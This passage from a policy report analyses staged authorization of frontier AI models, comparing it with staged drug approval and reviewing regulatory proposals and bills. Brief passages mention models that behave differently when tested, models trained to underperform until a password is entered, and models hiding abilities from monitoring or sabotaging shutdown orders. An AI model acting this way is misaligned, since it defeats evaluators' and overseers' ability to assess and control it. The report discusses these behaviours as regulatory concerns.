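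The first users get some of the benefits during the stage, which reduces C. Suppose that full release of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, would bring 2 units of benefit a month, and that its 50 partners can capture a quarter of that. Each month of the partner stage then loses 1.5 units. Four months lose 6 units, which is more than the 4.95 that staging avoids in the worked example, so the stage as designed is not worthwhile.

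A shorter stage might be worthwhile. The early weeks usually reveal more than the later ones, because people run into the common problems first. If d reaches 0.3 after one month and 0.42 after two, the first month avoids about 3 units of harm at a cost of 1.5, while the second avoids only another 1.2 at the same cost. On these numbers, the regulator should end the stage after a month unless it can change the users or tools so that the stage reveals something new. With H at 1,000 instead of 100, the same calculation would favour all four months. People who disagree about how long to wait therefore often disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be, which a few months of use will not settle.

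### Whether small advances need stages

Sceptics of staged release point out that most new models are only slightly better than the ones already on sale. If people can already do nearly everything the new model allows, releasing it gradually prevents almost no harm. Staging also seems unnecessary if the developer has tests that draw out dangerous abilities, a safety margin in case the tests miss some, safeguards that resist attack, and good monitoring for misuse.

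H should include only the harm that a release adds to what existing models already make possible, which may be tiny for a minor update. But a model whose overall improvement is ordinary can still improve sharply on some tasks. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, yet it solved tasks that no earlier public model had solved in METR's tests. A small gain in reliability can also matter a great deal when a dangerous task has many steps. If a task has twenty steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step completes all of them about 12% of the time, and a model that is 97% reliable does so about 54% of the time.

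The case for relying on other measures is weaker, because developers do not yet implement them well. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, found that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Yet they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The objection was also more persuasive before any model had shown seriously dangerous abilities. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview because of what it could do suggests that one now has, at least in cybersecurity.

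A sensible scheme would stage only some releases. A small update could go straight to the public after a repeat of the main tests, unless it would worsen an unrepaired weakness in models already on sale. If a model can do a dangerous task that its predecessors could not, it should start with few users, even if its average scores have barely changed.

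## Staged approval of medicines as a model

For decades, drug regulators have had to choose between early access and better evidence. They have approved some medicines provisionally and for narrow groups of patients, and researchers have since counted how many turned out to work. The findings are relevant to staged authorization for AI, although frontier models differ from drugs in ways that limit the comparison.

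### From trial phases to adaptive licensing

Before selling a new drug, a company has to test it on progressively larger groups. After animal studies, a Phase I trial checks for basic toxicity, typically in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials give the drug to patients, often a hundred or more, and Phase III trials to several hundred or several thousand. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether the drug may go on sale. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the regulator sees the trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company and often orders further studies after approval.

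Like the stages of an AI release, each phase exposes more people only after a smaller group has been exposed safely. But the phases are part of an experiment conducted before the drug is on the market. In a typical Phase III trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to another treatment, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. The partner stage of Heron, the invented model, would have no comparison group, so if cyberattacks rose during those four months, the regulator could not easily tell whether Heron had contributed.

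Even a large trial leaves a lot unknown. By the rule of three, a reaction that none of 3,000 patients suffered could still affect one patient in 1,000. Yet once approved, a drug goes from a few thousand closely watched people to anyone whose doctor prescribes it. Eichler, Oye and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive licensing*, criticise this binary decision for treating an experimental therapy as fully vetted from the moment of licensing. They favour learning in steps, with the regulator revising the licence as evidence comes in. The team reviewed eight existing proposals and concluded that any such scheme would need tighter control of prescribing and closer surveillance of patients, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' notice *Gradual versus binary drug licensing process* (2012).

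*From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) describes how staged approval would work. The company, the regulator and the bodies that pay for medicines agree on a plan before the first approval. The company runs small trials in a well-defined group, usually people with a serious condition and no good treatment, and the regulator approves the drug only for that group. Further trials, patient registries and health records then supply more evidence. At several points, the regulator uses this evidence to extend the approval to other groups, restrict it or withdraw it.

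Under this scheme, the expected benefits must outweigh the expected risks at every step, as in ordinary licensing, but the regulator doesn't have to be as certain that they do. It can approve on the balance of probabilities if the uncertainty is temporary and the company has committed to a plan for reducing it.

Eichler and colleagues also distinguish a drug's inherent risk, the likelihood that it harms a patient, from its realised risk, the number of patients it actually harms. Better monitoring lowers only the realised risk. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe limb defects when women took it during pregnancy, had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide by the time doctors made the connection. With the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, doctors made the connection in 2005 after three cases of a rare brain disease. In the earlier formula, monitoring reduced s, the share of the harm that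 happens before anyone acts.

These successes involved rare and striking medical conditions. Eichler and colleagues concede that regulators still struggle to detect a small increase in something common, such as heart attacks among diabetics. Much of the harm from an AI model could be of this kind. A model that made fraud 5% more frequent would add to a very large number of frauds that happen anyway, and no single case would show that the model was involved.

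### The European pilot and its critics

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, tested staged approval from 2014 to 2016 under the name adaptive pathways. It invited companies to submit drugs still in development, with a plan for moving from a very restricted group of patients to wider ones. According to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, the agency received 62 applications and selected 18 for detailed meetings. Of these, six received formal advice from EMA together with health technology assessment bodies, which judge whether a drug is worth paying for, and one received scientific advice from EMA alone. EMA found most of the proposals unsuitable and told the companies to develop their drugs in the usual way.

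EMA presented the pilot as a success because it had brought regulators, assessors, patients and companies together early, which is a modest achievement. Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) point out in *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation* that the project ended before any of the drugs had received marketing authorisation. It therefore tested whether companies could write a plan for staged approval, but no regulator had to widen or narrow an approval.

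A statement from the German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, published by Medical Xpress as *Adaptive pathways* (2016), quotes EMA's finding that most of the plans were vague about why they would collect data from everyday care. Few explained how such data could confirm that a drug worked. The institute also complained that EMA had no proposals of its own and withheld details of the seven cases as trade secrets. Prescrire's *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016), a joint press release from three groups critical of the industry, notes that some of the seven stalled when more detailed advice cast doubt on their methods.

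Davis and colleagues argue more broadly that adaptive pathways lowers the standard of evidence, because companies could win approval with smaller and shorter trials, perhaps without Phase III. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in Phase II fail in Phase III, mostly because they prove unsafe or ineffective. Davis and colleagues infer that a drug approved after Phase II has an even chance of being unsafe, ineffective or both. This is probably somewhat too pessimistic, since some drugs fail for other reasons and a regulator would try to pick the most promising. But even a one-in-three failure rate would be high for medicines already on sale.

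They also doubt that data from ordinary use can make up for weak trials. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to take a drug with people who did not, once suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women against heart attacks and dementia, but randomised trials overturned both findings. For the diabetes drug pioglitazone, more than a dozen observational studies failed to settle whether it causes bladder cancer.

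Records from a limited AI release are observational in the same way, because organisations that apply for early access and pass vetting are likely to be more careful than later customers. A regulator could choose at random which vetted applicants to admit first and compare them with those still waiting. This would help measure common effects, such as errors in staff members' work, but would do little to reveal rare disasters.

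EMA replied that it had not changed the standard for approval, because a drug still needed a positive balance of benefits and risks in a defined group. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* reports that EMA also said unreliable substitute measures of patients' health are a problem throughout drug regulation. A coalition of more than 400 cancer patient groups supported the scheme, while payers in several countries rejected it for shifting risk from companies to patients. EMA was right that the standard had not changed, but that does not answer the main objection, which is that a regulator can make more mistakes by applying the same standard to weaker data.

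The pilot also raised questions about EMA's authority. *Biomodifying the 'natural'* reports criticism that EMA was in effect opening early approval to a wider range of products after the European Parliament had refused to. An AI regulator that improvised stages under a general power to approve models could face the same complaint.

### Conditional and accelerated approval

Adaptive pathways relied on conditional marketing authorisation, an existing European instrument in use since 2006. It is open to medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists four requirements: the balance of benefits and risks must be positive, the company must be likely to supply comprehensive data later, the drug must fill an unmet need, and the benefit of having it immediately must exceed the risk of the missing data. Each authorisation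 comes with specific obligations. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* describes those for gene therapies, which include longer follow-up of haemophilia patients and, for several cancer products, randomised comparisons.

A conditional authorisation lasts one year and must be renewed until the data are complete, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. A similar expiry date would suit a staged AI scheme, but the requirement of unmet need would be harder to satisfy. The case for approving on thin evidence is weaker for most AI releases because most people waiting for a new model can keep using last year's, while a patient with an untreatable cancer has nothing else to try.

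The gene therapy Zynteglo went through both European schemes. Citeline's *EU Hat Trick For Bluebird's Beta-Thalassemia Gene Therapy* reports that the maker, bluebird bio, credited adaptive pathways with helping to smooth the therapy's way to market. According to Drug Target Review's *EU conditional marketing authorisation announced for ZYNTEGLO* (2019), the conditional authorisation of May 2019 covered only patients aged 12 or over who had a blood disorder requiring regular transfusions, did not have one particular genotype, and were suitable for a stem cell transplant but had no matched donor in the family. The European Commission withdrew the authorisation in March 2022 at the company's request, for what EMA's *Zynteglo* calls commercial reasons. Regulators who plan a sequence of wider approvals cannot make a company stay in the market long enough to complete it.

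The American counterpart is accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992. It allows the agency to approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run confirmatory trials. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trials succeed, and the company or the agency can withdraw it if they fail.

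Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined what became of such approvals. They took 90 cancer indications, meaning approved uses of a drug for a particular cancer, that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and followed them until November 2024:

| Outcome | Indications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 51 | 57% |
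| Withdrawn | 16 | 18% |
| Still under accelerated approval | 23 | 26% |
| Patients shown to live longer | 27 | 30% |
| No survival benefit found | 30 | 33% |
| Effect on survival unknown | 33 | 37% |

The first three rows describe the FDA's decisions, and the last three describe the evidence on survival. Only 25 of the 51 converted indications had evidence that patients lived longer. The FDA converted the other 26 based on surrogate endpoints, the same kind of measurement it had used to grant provisional approval.

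Naci and colleagues then used insurance claims to estimate how many people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, had received these drugs early, and modelled how long they lived compared with patients on standard treatment. About 179,000 people gained a combined total of some 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain. In breast cancer, indications without a survival benefit took an average of 36 months to be converted or withdrawn, compared with 16 months for those with one, so most early users received drugs that did not extend their lives.

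The totals are uncertain because the model counts missing survival data as no gain, which may understate the benefit, and assigns doubtful cases to whichever use of a drug had a proven benefit, which may overstate it. But other studies of the evidence had similar results. For 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) reports that 63% became regular approvals and only 43% showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. For 1992 to 2022, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a significant effect on survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials.

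In BioSpace's *AACR*, an FDA spokesperson disagreed, saying that the "overwhelming majority" of products had shown clinical benefit. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a benefit. A drug that slows a tumour may spare a patient some pain without lengthening life, and survival figures alone would not show that.

An AI regulator would also depend on surrogates, such as incident reports, blocked requests and test scores, because it cannot observe in a four-month stage whether a model will one day contribute to a catastrophe. The American record suggests that expansion decisions should require a different kind of evidence from what justified the first stage. If a benchmark justified the partner stage, a better score on the same benchmark should not be enough for public release. The record is less useful for estimating how often hidden dangers emerge, because most of the disappointing cancer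 drugs were ineffective rather than toxic.

### Where approval regulation fits frontier AI

Drug approval works partly because of conditions in the industry and the institutions around it. Carpenter and Ezell ask which of these conditions also exist in AI. A regulator has to know which products and firms its rules cover, and it has to be able to see the tests and stop firms that evade regulation.

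Some of the conditions hold reasonably well. The leading developers are few and well known, and the cost of training may keep their number small. Large companies can afford staff to prepare reports and deal with officials. A training run also uses so much computing power that data centre operators could notice an unreported one.

Tests of AI models are harder for regulators to observe than clinical trials. A drug company can hardly hide a trial, because the drug must be registered with the FDA and the work involves hospitals, funders and outside statisticians. An AI developer can test a model on its own servers and leave an awkward result undocumented. Bank supervision gives a sense of how much oversight AI may need. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and they track hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter. Even with established institutions, follow-up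 duties are hard to enforce. For drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments five years after approval.

Approval rules are also easier to evade in AI than in medicine. Health insurers generally pay only for recognised products, so an unapproved drug has few buyers, but AI has no equivalent check. A drug that fails in development endangers almost nobody, whereas someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model and use them. Smaller firms can alter a released model, and developers can work in countries with weaker rules.

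Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI. The other, which they think may be more important, is that AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk, whereas drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined risks. They do not conclude that approval regulation is impossible. *Certified Safe* cites their analysis and still argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration, after some preparatory steps. The Ada Lovelace Institute has used the FDA as a model for its own proposal.

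### How a model differs from a drug

A frontier model keeps changing after approval, while a drug stays the same molecule. Medicine has begun to face a similar problem with treatments that laboratories tailor to each patient's genes. Eichler and colleagues discuss these treatments, for which other researchers have suggested approving a master product conventionally and its custom-made variants by a separate route. An AI regulator could treat a base model and its fine-tuned versions similarly. This is difficult in both fields because a minor change to a molecule can significantly alter its toxicity, and a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

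Medicines and AI models also differ in who bears the harm. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient, who has usually agreed to take it and stands to gain from it. A drug given to 500 people can therefore poison at most about 500, but one of 500 users of an AI model could harm thousands of strangers who never agreed to the risk. The argument that desperate patients may reasonably accept uncertainty is therefore weaker when applied to AI, since a model's users cannot accept it on behalf of everyone else.

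Some medicines also endanger people who do not take them. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, and some biological products carry a risk of transmitting disease. Regulators still approve these products, taking the wider danger into account. But specialists in infectious disease know many of the warning signs to look for, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, and AI regulators mostly do not.

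Drug companies must also name a use in advance. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease in a particular group, so it can weigh benefits against risks for that use. A general-purpose model has no such specified use, and people may use the same one to write software, get medical advice or plan a robbery. A regulator could restrict each stage to named uses, as Heron's tables of permitted capabilities and tools begin to do, but this would give up some of the benefit of a general-purpose product.

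Approving a drug for a specific use does not confine it to that use. Eichler and colleagues say that physicians have near-complete freedom to prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, and they regard this as an obstacle to adaptive licensing, particularly in the United States. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers has more control over how it is used. The developer can refuse some requests, inspect logs and close accounts, while a drug company has no control over its pills once a pharmacist has sold them.

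AI has no equivalent of the prescriber, however. Patients can generally get powerful drugs only through a doctor, who has professional training and can lose a licence, whereas anyone with an email address can sign up for a chatbot. Eichler and colleagues suggest starting adaptive licensing with diseases that only a few specialist centres treat. Vetted organisations could similarly play part of the doctor's role in a partner stage, but nobody would play it once the model went on general sale.

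Doctors are also imperfect gatekeepers. Davis and colleagues cite cases in which doctors kept prescribing drugs to unsuitable patients despite repeated warnings, and doubt that regulators can easily withdraw a drug that the public regards as a breakthrough. Switching off a hosted model is technically much simpler than withdrawing a drug, but the political resistance might be just as strong, especially if hospitals and businesses had come to depend on the model.

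Unlike a drug, a frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Criminals will also search for ways around its safeguards, and one who finds a method can publish it for others to use.

### Whether regulators can learn as they go

Carpenter and Ezell's main reply to such difficulties is that drug regulation began without the favorable conditions it has now. The 1906 US law let officials inspect and remove drugs only after they had gone on sale. Manufacturers did not have to prove that a drug works until 1962. Statistics, pharmacology and clinical trial design developed alongside the FDA, and each improvement made stricter rules more practical. AI regulators could start with registration and incident reporting, then use what they learn to build an approval system later.

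Competition between countries does not necessarily drive standards down. European drug regulators used to accept weaker experiments, and summaries instead of full data. Over time they moved towards the stricter American approach, and many observers now consider them more demanding than American regulators.

However, this history took most of a century, and some of its main advances followed disasters such as the poisonings of 1937. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning suits catastrophic AI risks poorly, because the first serious failure might be hard to recover from. For models that could cause such a failure, a regulator would need demanding tests before the first stage and could not accept the thinner initial evidence that adaptive licensing accepts.

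## Designs proposed for frontier AI

Adaptive licensing plans in medicine set out, before a drug's first approval, how that approval might later widen. Most written designs for frontier AI describe at length how a regulator would judge whether a developer may release a model, but give much less detail on how access would then expand from the first users to everyone else.

### Deployment rules matched to assessed risk

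Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the assessed risk of a model should determine the rules for deploying it. Their example has four classes:

| Result of the assessment | Example | Deployment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk very unlikely | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights | Limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties; careful monitoring |
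| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines and could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, banned applications, strict monitoring |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

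Under the paper's rule for uncertain cases, a model could join the lowest-risk class and lose its extra restrictions if a monitoring period of, say, 12 months produces no clear evidence of severe risk.

This falls short of a staged release. An uncertain model may be on general sale from the first day, so the year of monitoring does not limit how many people a hidden danger could reach. After the year, the restrictions lapse unless someone finds clear evidence against the model, which shifts the burden of proof. The main restriction to lapse is the limit on who may receive the weights. The design would therefore permit the least reversible step by default, since a developer cannot take weights back once it has handed them over.

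A year is a long time to monitor a frontier model. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 after about five months, so many customers might have stopped using the model before the monitoring ended, and the later months would yield less evidence. But the wait would barely inconvenience the public, because ordinary customers could use the model throughout.

Anderljung and colleagues (2023) left open who should decide whether a model may be deployed. They discussed voluntary certification, an authority that punishes breaches of safety standards, and licensing. To get and keep a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it met the standards. A development licence could add duties before training starts, such as protecting the model from theft. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models available at the time.

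They also suggest staging across generations of models. Developers would avoid large jumps in capability. A standard could define a large jump as a multiple of the computing power used to train the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for more efficient training methods. If the limit were three times, a developer that wanted to use ten times the computing power would first have to build and assess two intermediate models. This would give testers a better idea of what to expect, but it depends on someone having shown that the previous model was safe.

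The paper raises several objections to its own plan, including that licensing could concentrate power in the few companies that hold licences and that officials could abuse their control over AI for narrow political ends. Staging would make the second problem worse, since every decision on whether to expand deployment would give officials another opportunity to favour one company over another.

### Certification modelled on medicine and aviation

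In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop examine how the FDA's methods could inform oversight of foundation models, which include frontier models. Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons* describes the proposal as applying the FDA's principles for high-risk medical devices to AI. Citing the paper, *Certified Safe* reports that FDA officials can inspect a drug company's data and systems at will and that they review new safety data on approved drugs every six to 12 months. An AI regulator could schedule decisions on expanding a model's deployment around similar reviews. *Certified Safe* notes, however, that Stein and Dunlop offer recommendations rather than a detailed model of an approval process.

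The AI Now Institute (2024) questions whether the FDA's approach suits foundation models. The approach works most directly for a finished application, where a regulator can check whether the product is safe and effective for its purpose. For the underlying model, the regulator would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which may be impossible. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks across a whole system, may be a better guide. Staging partly answers this objection, because a model that 50 named organisations may use for named tasks is much more like an application than a publicly available model is. It no longer answers the objection at the public stage, when the limits on use mostly disappear.

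*Certified Safe* describes the most detailed process, based mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft. It starts before training, when the developer tells a hypothetical Federal AI Administration how much computing power it plans to use. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations go through the full process, and the agency can also require it for smaller models with unusual designs.

The developer must then obtain a training authorization. In its application, the developer describes the model and training data, sets a timetable, and explains the safety measures and data centre security. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, with a tolerance range for each prediction. A board of officials and independent experts checks these claims before training may begin.

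During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model and compares the results with its forecasts. If a result falls outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board can halt the run, for example if the model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through. These forecasts would be useful to a regulator even if testing found nothing dangerous, because a developer that has misjudged the abilities it was measuring has probably missed others.

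While training continues, the agency leads on the list of requirements for approval, called the certification basis, and the developer plans the experiments. Aviation requirements can be very specific. An American rule requires a twin-engine aircraft that has reached 400 feet after take-off to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. For the Airbus A380, the FAA added 32 special conditions to the standard list. *Certified Safe* recommends requirements as testable as these where possible, but accepts that early versions may have to rely more on general principles. The list would also depend on the intended users, so a model for trusted employees might face fewer requirements on bias than a public one.

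After training, the developer runs the experiments and submits the results, with an argument for each requirement that the results do not settle directly. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, ideally without telling the developer which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can alter it or propose a different deployment to which the requirement does not apply. The developer may prefer to change the deployment, because altering the model means repeating many of the experiments.

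If the agency is satisfied, it issues two documents. The model deployment card states where and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. It can also require outside monitoring and emergency shutdown procedures. The instructions for continued safety provide for repeated tests, incident reports and inspections after release. The certificate needs no regular renewal, though the agency can suspend or revoke it.

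A deployment card could serve as the permit for a single stage. If Heron's card limited use to 50 partners, selling the model to the public would be illegal until the agency certified it for public use. However, the process includes no plan for moving from a narrow card to a wider one and no deadline for the developer to report results. A company that failed a requirement for public release might settle for a narrow release indefinitely.

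*Certified Safe* rates five of the obstacles to its own scheme as deep, meaning that approval regulation needs much more work on them to succeed. The first two are that the list of requirements may be incomplete and the experiments may be unreliable. The third is that developers may deploy models secretly, especially inside the company. The fourth is that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is likely to become outdated. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The fifth is the risk that the process slows American developers enough for the country to lose its lead.

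The paper gives dishonest testing a milder rating because it is unclear how serious the problem would be, though its examples are worrying. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Researchers have shown that a developer could similarly train a model to imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. The FAA, whose process the scheme copies, exempted Boeing's 737 MAX from a requirement in 2014, and Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. An agency that repeated experiments on the submitted model would catch false reports, but it would also need proof that customers later received the same model.

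### A release gate and a system of permanent tiers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a simpler decision before release. The paper, published online in July 2025, describes national regulation as the first of four institutions. The other three are an international agency, an agreement to control advanced chips and a joint development project led by the United States. National rules would develop in four phases: risk assessments before large training runs, better security, reports and audits from data centres, and finally a "release gate".

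Under Belfield's proposal, a regulator would decide whether to authorise the deployment of a potentially high-risk model, based on tests by independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. If the tests did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield also expects oversight after release for unexpected uses and abilities. The proposal's four phases would build up the regulator's powers, and an authorised model would not have to go through a series of limited releases.

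The plan's strongest feature is its means of enforcement. Governments would let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepted the rules, so a developer that evaded them could lose the means to train its next model. As Belfield acknowledges, this works only while frontier training needs huge data centres. Better algorithms, or methods that spread training over many sites, would weaken the regulator's control over developers. The threat of losing access to chips is also of little use against a company that already has a dangerous model and the chips to run it.

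*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) divides AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone may use them anonymously or download the weights. Systems for exploration serve researchers and businesses, with registration and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Frontier systems are open only to vetted organisations with approved purposes. All use of these systems is logged, and they are not available for public download.

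An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each system to a tier by assessing its capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of error in its field of use (D), and its declared purpose and safety record (S). Each assessment points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one counts:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

The breadth of access, X, runs from 0 for no access to 1 for unrestricted anonymous downloading. It must stay within a limit B:

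X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The limit on a model's access, B, never rises as capability, autonomy or potential consequences increase, and never falls as evidence of safety improves. A developer could therefore gain wider access for its model by supplying better evidence. A system that has not yet met the safety requirements gets the narrowest access in its tier or goes provisionally into the next tier up.

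However, good evidence cannot move a model out of the tier that its capability requires. Heron can find security flaws and work unsupervised for hours, so its capability and autonomy would probably both place it in the frontier tier. Even if its four months with partners went perfectly, it could not go on general sale. Toh and Jain write that their scheme "is not a graduated release model", because it governs who may use a class of system, not how a developer introduces a new one.

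If the thresholds between tiers stay fixed while AI improves, almost every useful new model will end up restricted to vetted organisations. If they rise with the frontier, a model will move into a more open tier merely because newer models have overtaken it, even though it can do as much harm as before. That might be reasonable if defences had also improved, but the regulator would have to check. The paper gives no numerical values for B, so it does not settle how quickly access should widen. It acknowledges that limiting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish their weights regardless.

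### Anthropic's proposals for a power to block

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to regulate leading AI developers, including itself. Its Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed that developers test their models for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI development, show how they have reduced the risks, and publish the findings. Quartz (2026) reported that the testing would be independent and mandatory, and that the government could block or delay a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that even more aggressive regulation might become necessary if AI systems grew more threatening.

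Mandatory tests can achieve little if the agency running them cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. The requirement would then restrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to test on time. The American drug law of 1938 had the same weakness. A power to delay release would fix this only if the agency could use it when tests were unfinished, as well as when they had found a danger.

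Amodei went further in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation he outlines would also place evaluators inside the laboratories, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Such a wait would limit one of the riskiest internal uses of a model. It would amount to a stage if someone had to review the evidence before the work could start. If the restriction ended automatically on day 90, researchers would have time to find problems, but the developer would not have to prove anything. It is also unclear whether 90 days is long enough to notice a serious failure, since Anthropic took until August to find a cybersecurity incident that had occurred in January.

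David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would bend regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic would benefit from rules that resemble its existing practice, because competitors would have to spend more to comply. However, the June thresholds would protect most small companies from that cost, and a power to block releases would also apply to Anthropic's. The objection is a good reason to keep developers from writing the tests, but it does not show that the tests are unnecessary.

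### Two bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsor the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees. The bill grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, whose frontier provisions closely follow the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

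Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk and how it uses the results to decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and an outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its own. A developer counts as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

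Independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending had adequate frameworks, monitoring and safeguards. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but also to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations. In its comments on the CAISI framework, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government team might be faster than a private industry built from nothing, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

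The bill considers a model's safeguards adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of an incident that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give the same answer, but many people would want a limit on the probability of catastrophe whatever the benefits, particularly when the victims have no share in them.

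The bill's closest equivalent to an expansion decision is its rule on "substantial modification", which covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model that make a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include releasing the weights, allowing customers to fine-tune the model and adding a feature. Officials would write the criteria, and each developer would explain in its framework how it applies them. The rule covers many of the changes that should prompt a new decision, but its definition is partly circular because a change counts only if it calls for an assessment. A developer could also argue that admitting another million customers changes nothing about the model.

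The definition of deployment could leave out some early stages because it excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This sensibly exempts red teams, but a company might also call a large partner programme an evaluation while the partners used the model for their everyday work.

Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also before the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with models already in use and requires no approval before release. The Department of Homeland Security would require large companies that host AI for others to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from answering requests and shut it down entirely. The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and run by companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Developers that only publish weights appear to fall outside the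 bill, because it applies only to companies that offer the model through a hosted service or something similar.

The department would also consider requiring a graduated set of "deployment corrections", changes to a released model's availability or functions in response to risk. Companies could slow the model, restrict access, disable a capability or return to an earlier version before shutting it down. Staged deployment uses many of the same limits but lifts them over time instead of imposing them. The bill has no procedure for widening access again, apart from the company's right to challenge an order.

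After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, and a company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to reconsider would not suspend the order. The maximum fine would be severe for a company that takes in $500 million a year (about $1.4 million a day), but one that takes in $50 billion a year (about $137 million a day) could pay it and keep running a profitable model.

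The larger weakness is that the Secretary must first find that an incident has occurred. An accident counts only if a model's unintended conduct has killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Other incidents, such as a model hiding an ability from a monitoring system or sabotaging a lawful order to shut down, count even if they cause no harm. The bill could therefore stop some failures early, but it would be a poor substitute for a limited first release.

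### Which designs provide for expansion

The designs differ most in what has to happen before more people can use a model:

| Design | Stages | Evidence | Who decides | Rule for widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Four risk classes | Risk assessments, outside testing, monitoring | Left open; possibly a licensing authority | Extra restrictions end after about 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk |
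| Ada Lovelace Institute | Modelled on FDA oversight | Modelled on FDA inspections and safety data | An FDA-style regulator | No detailed model |
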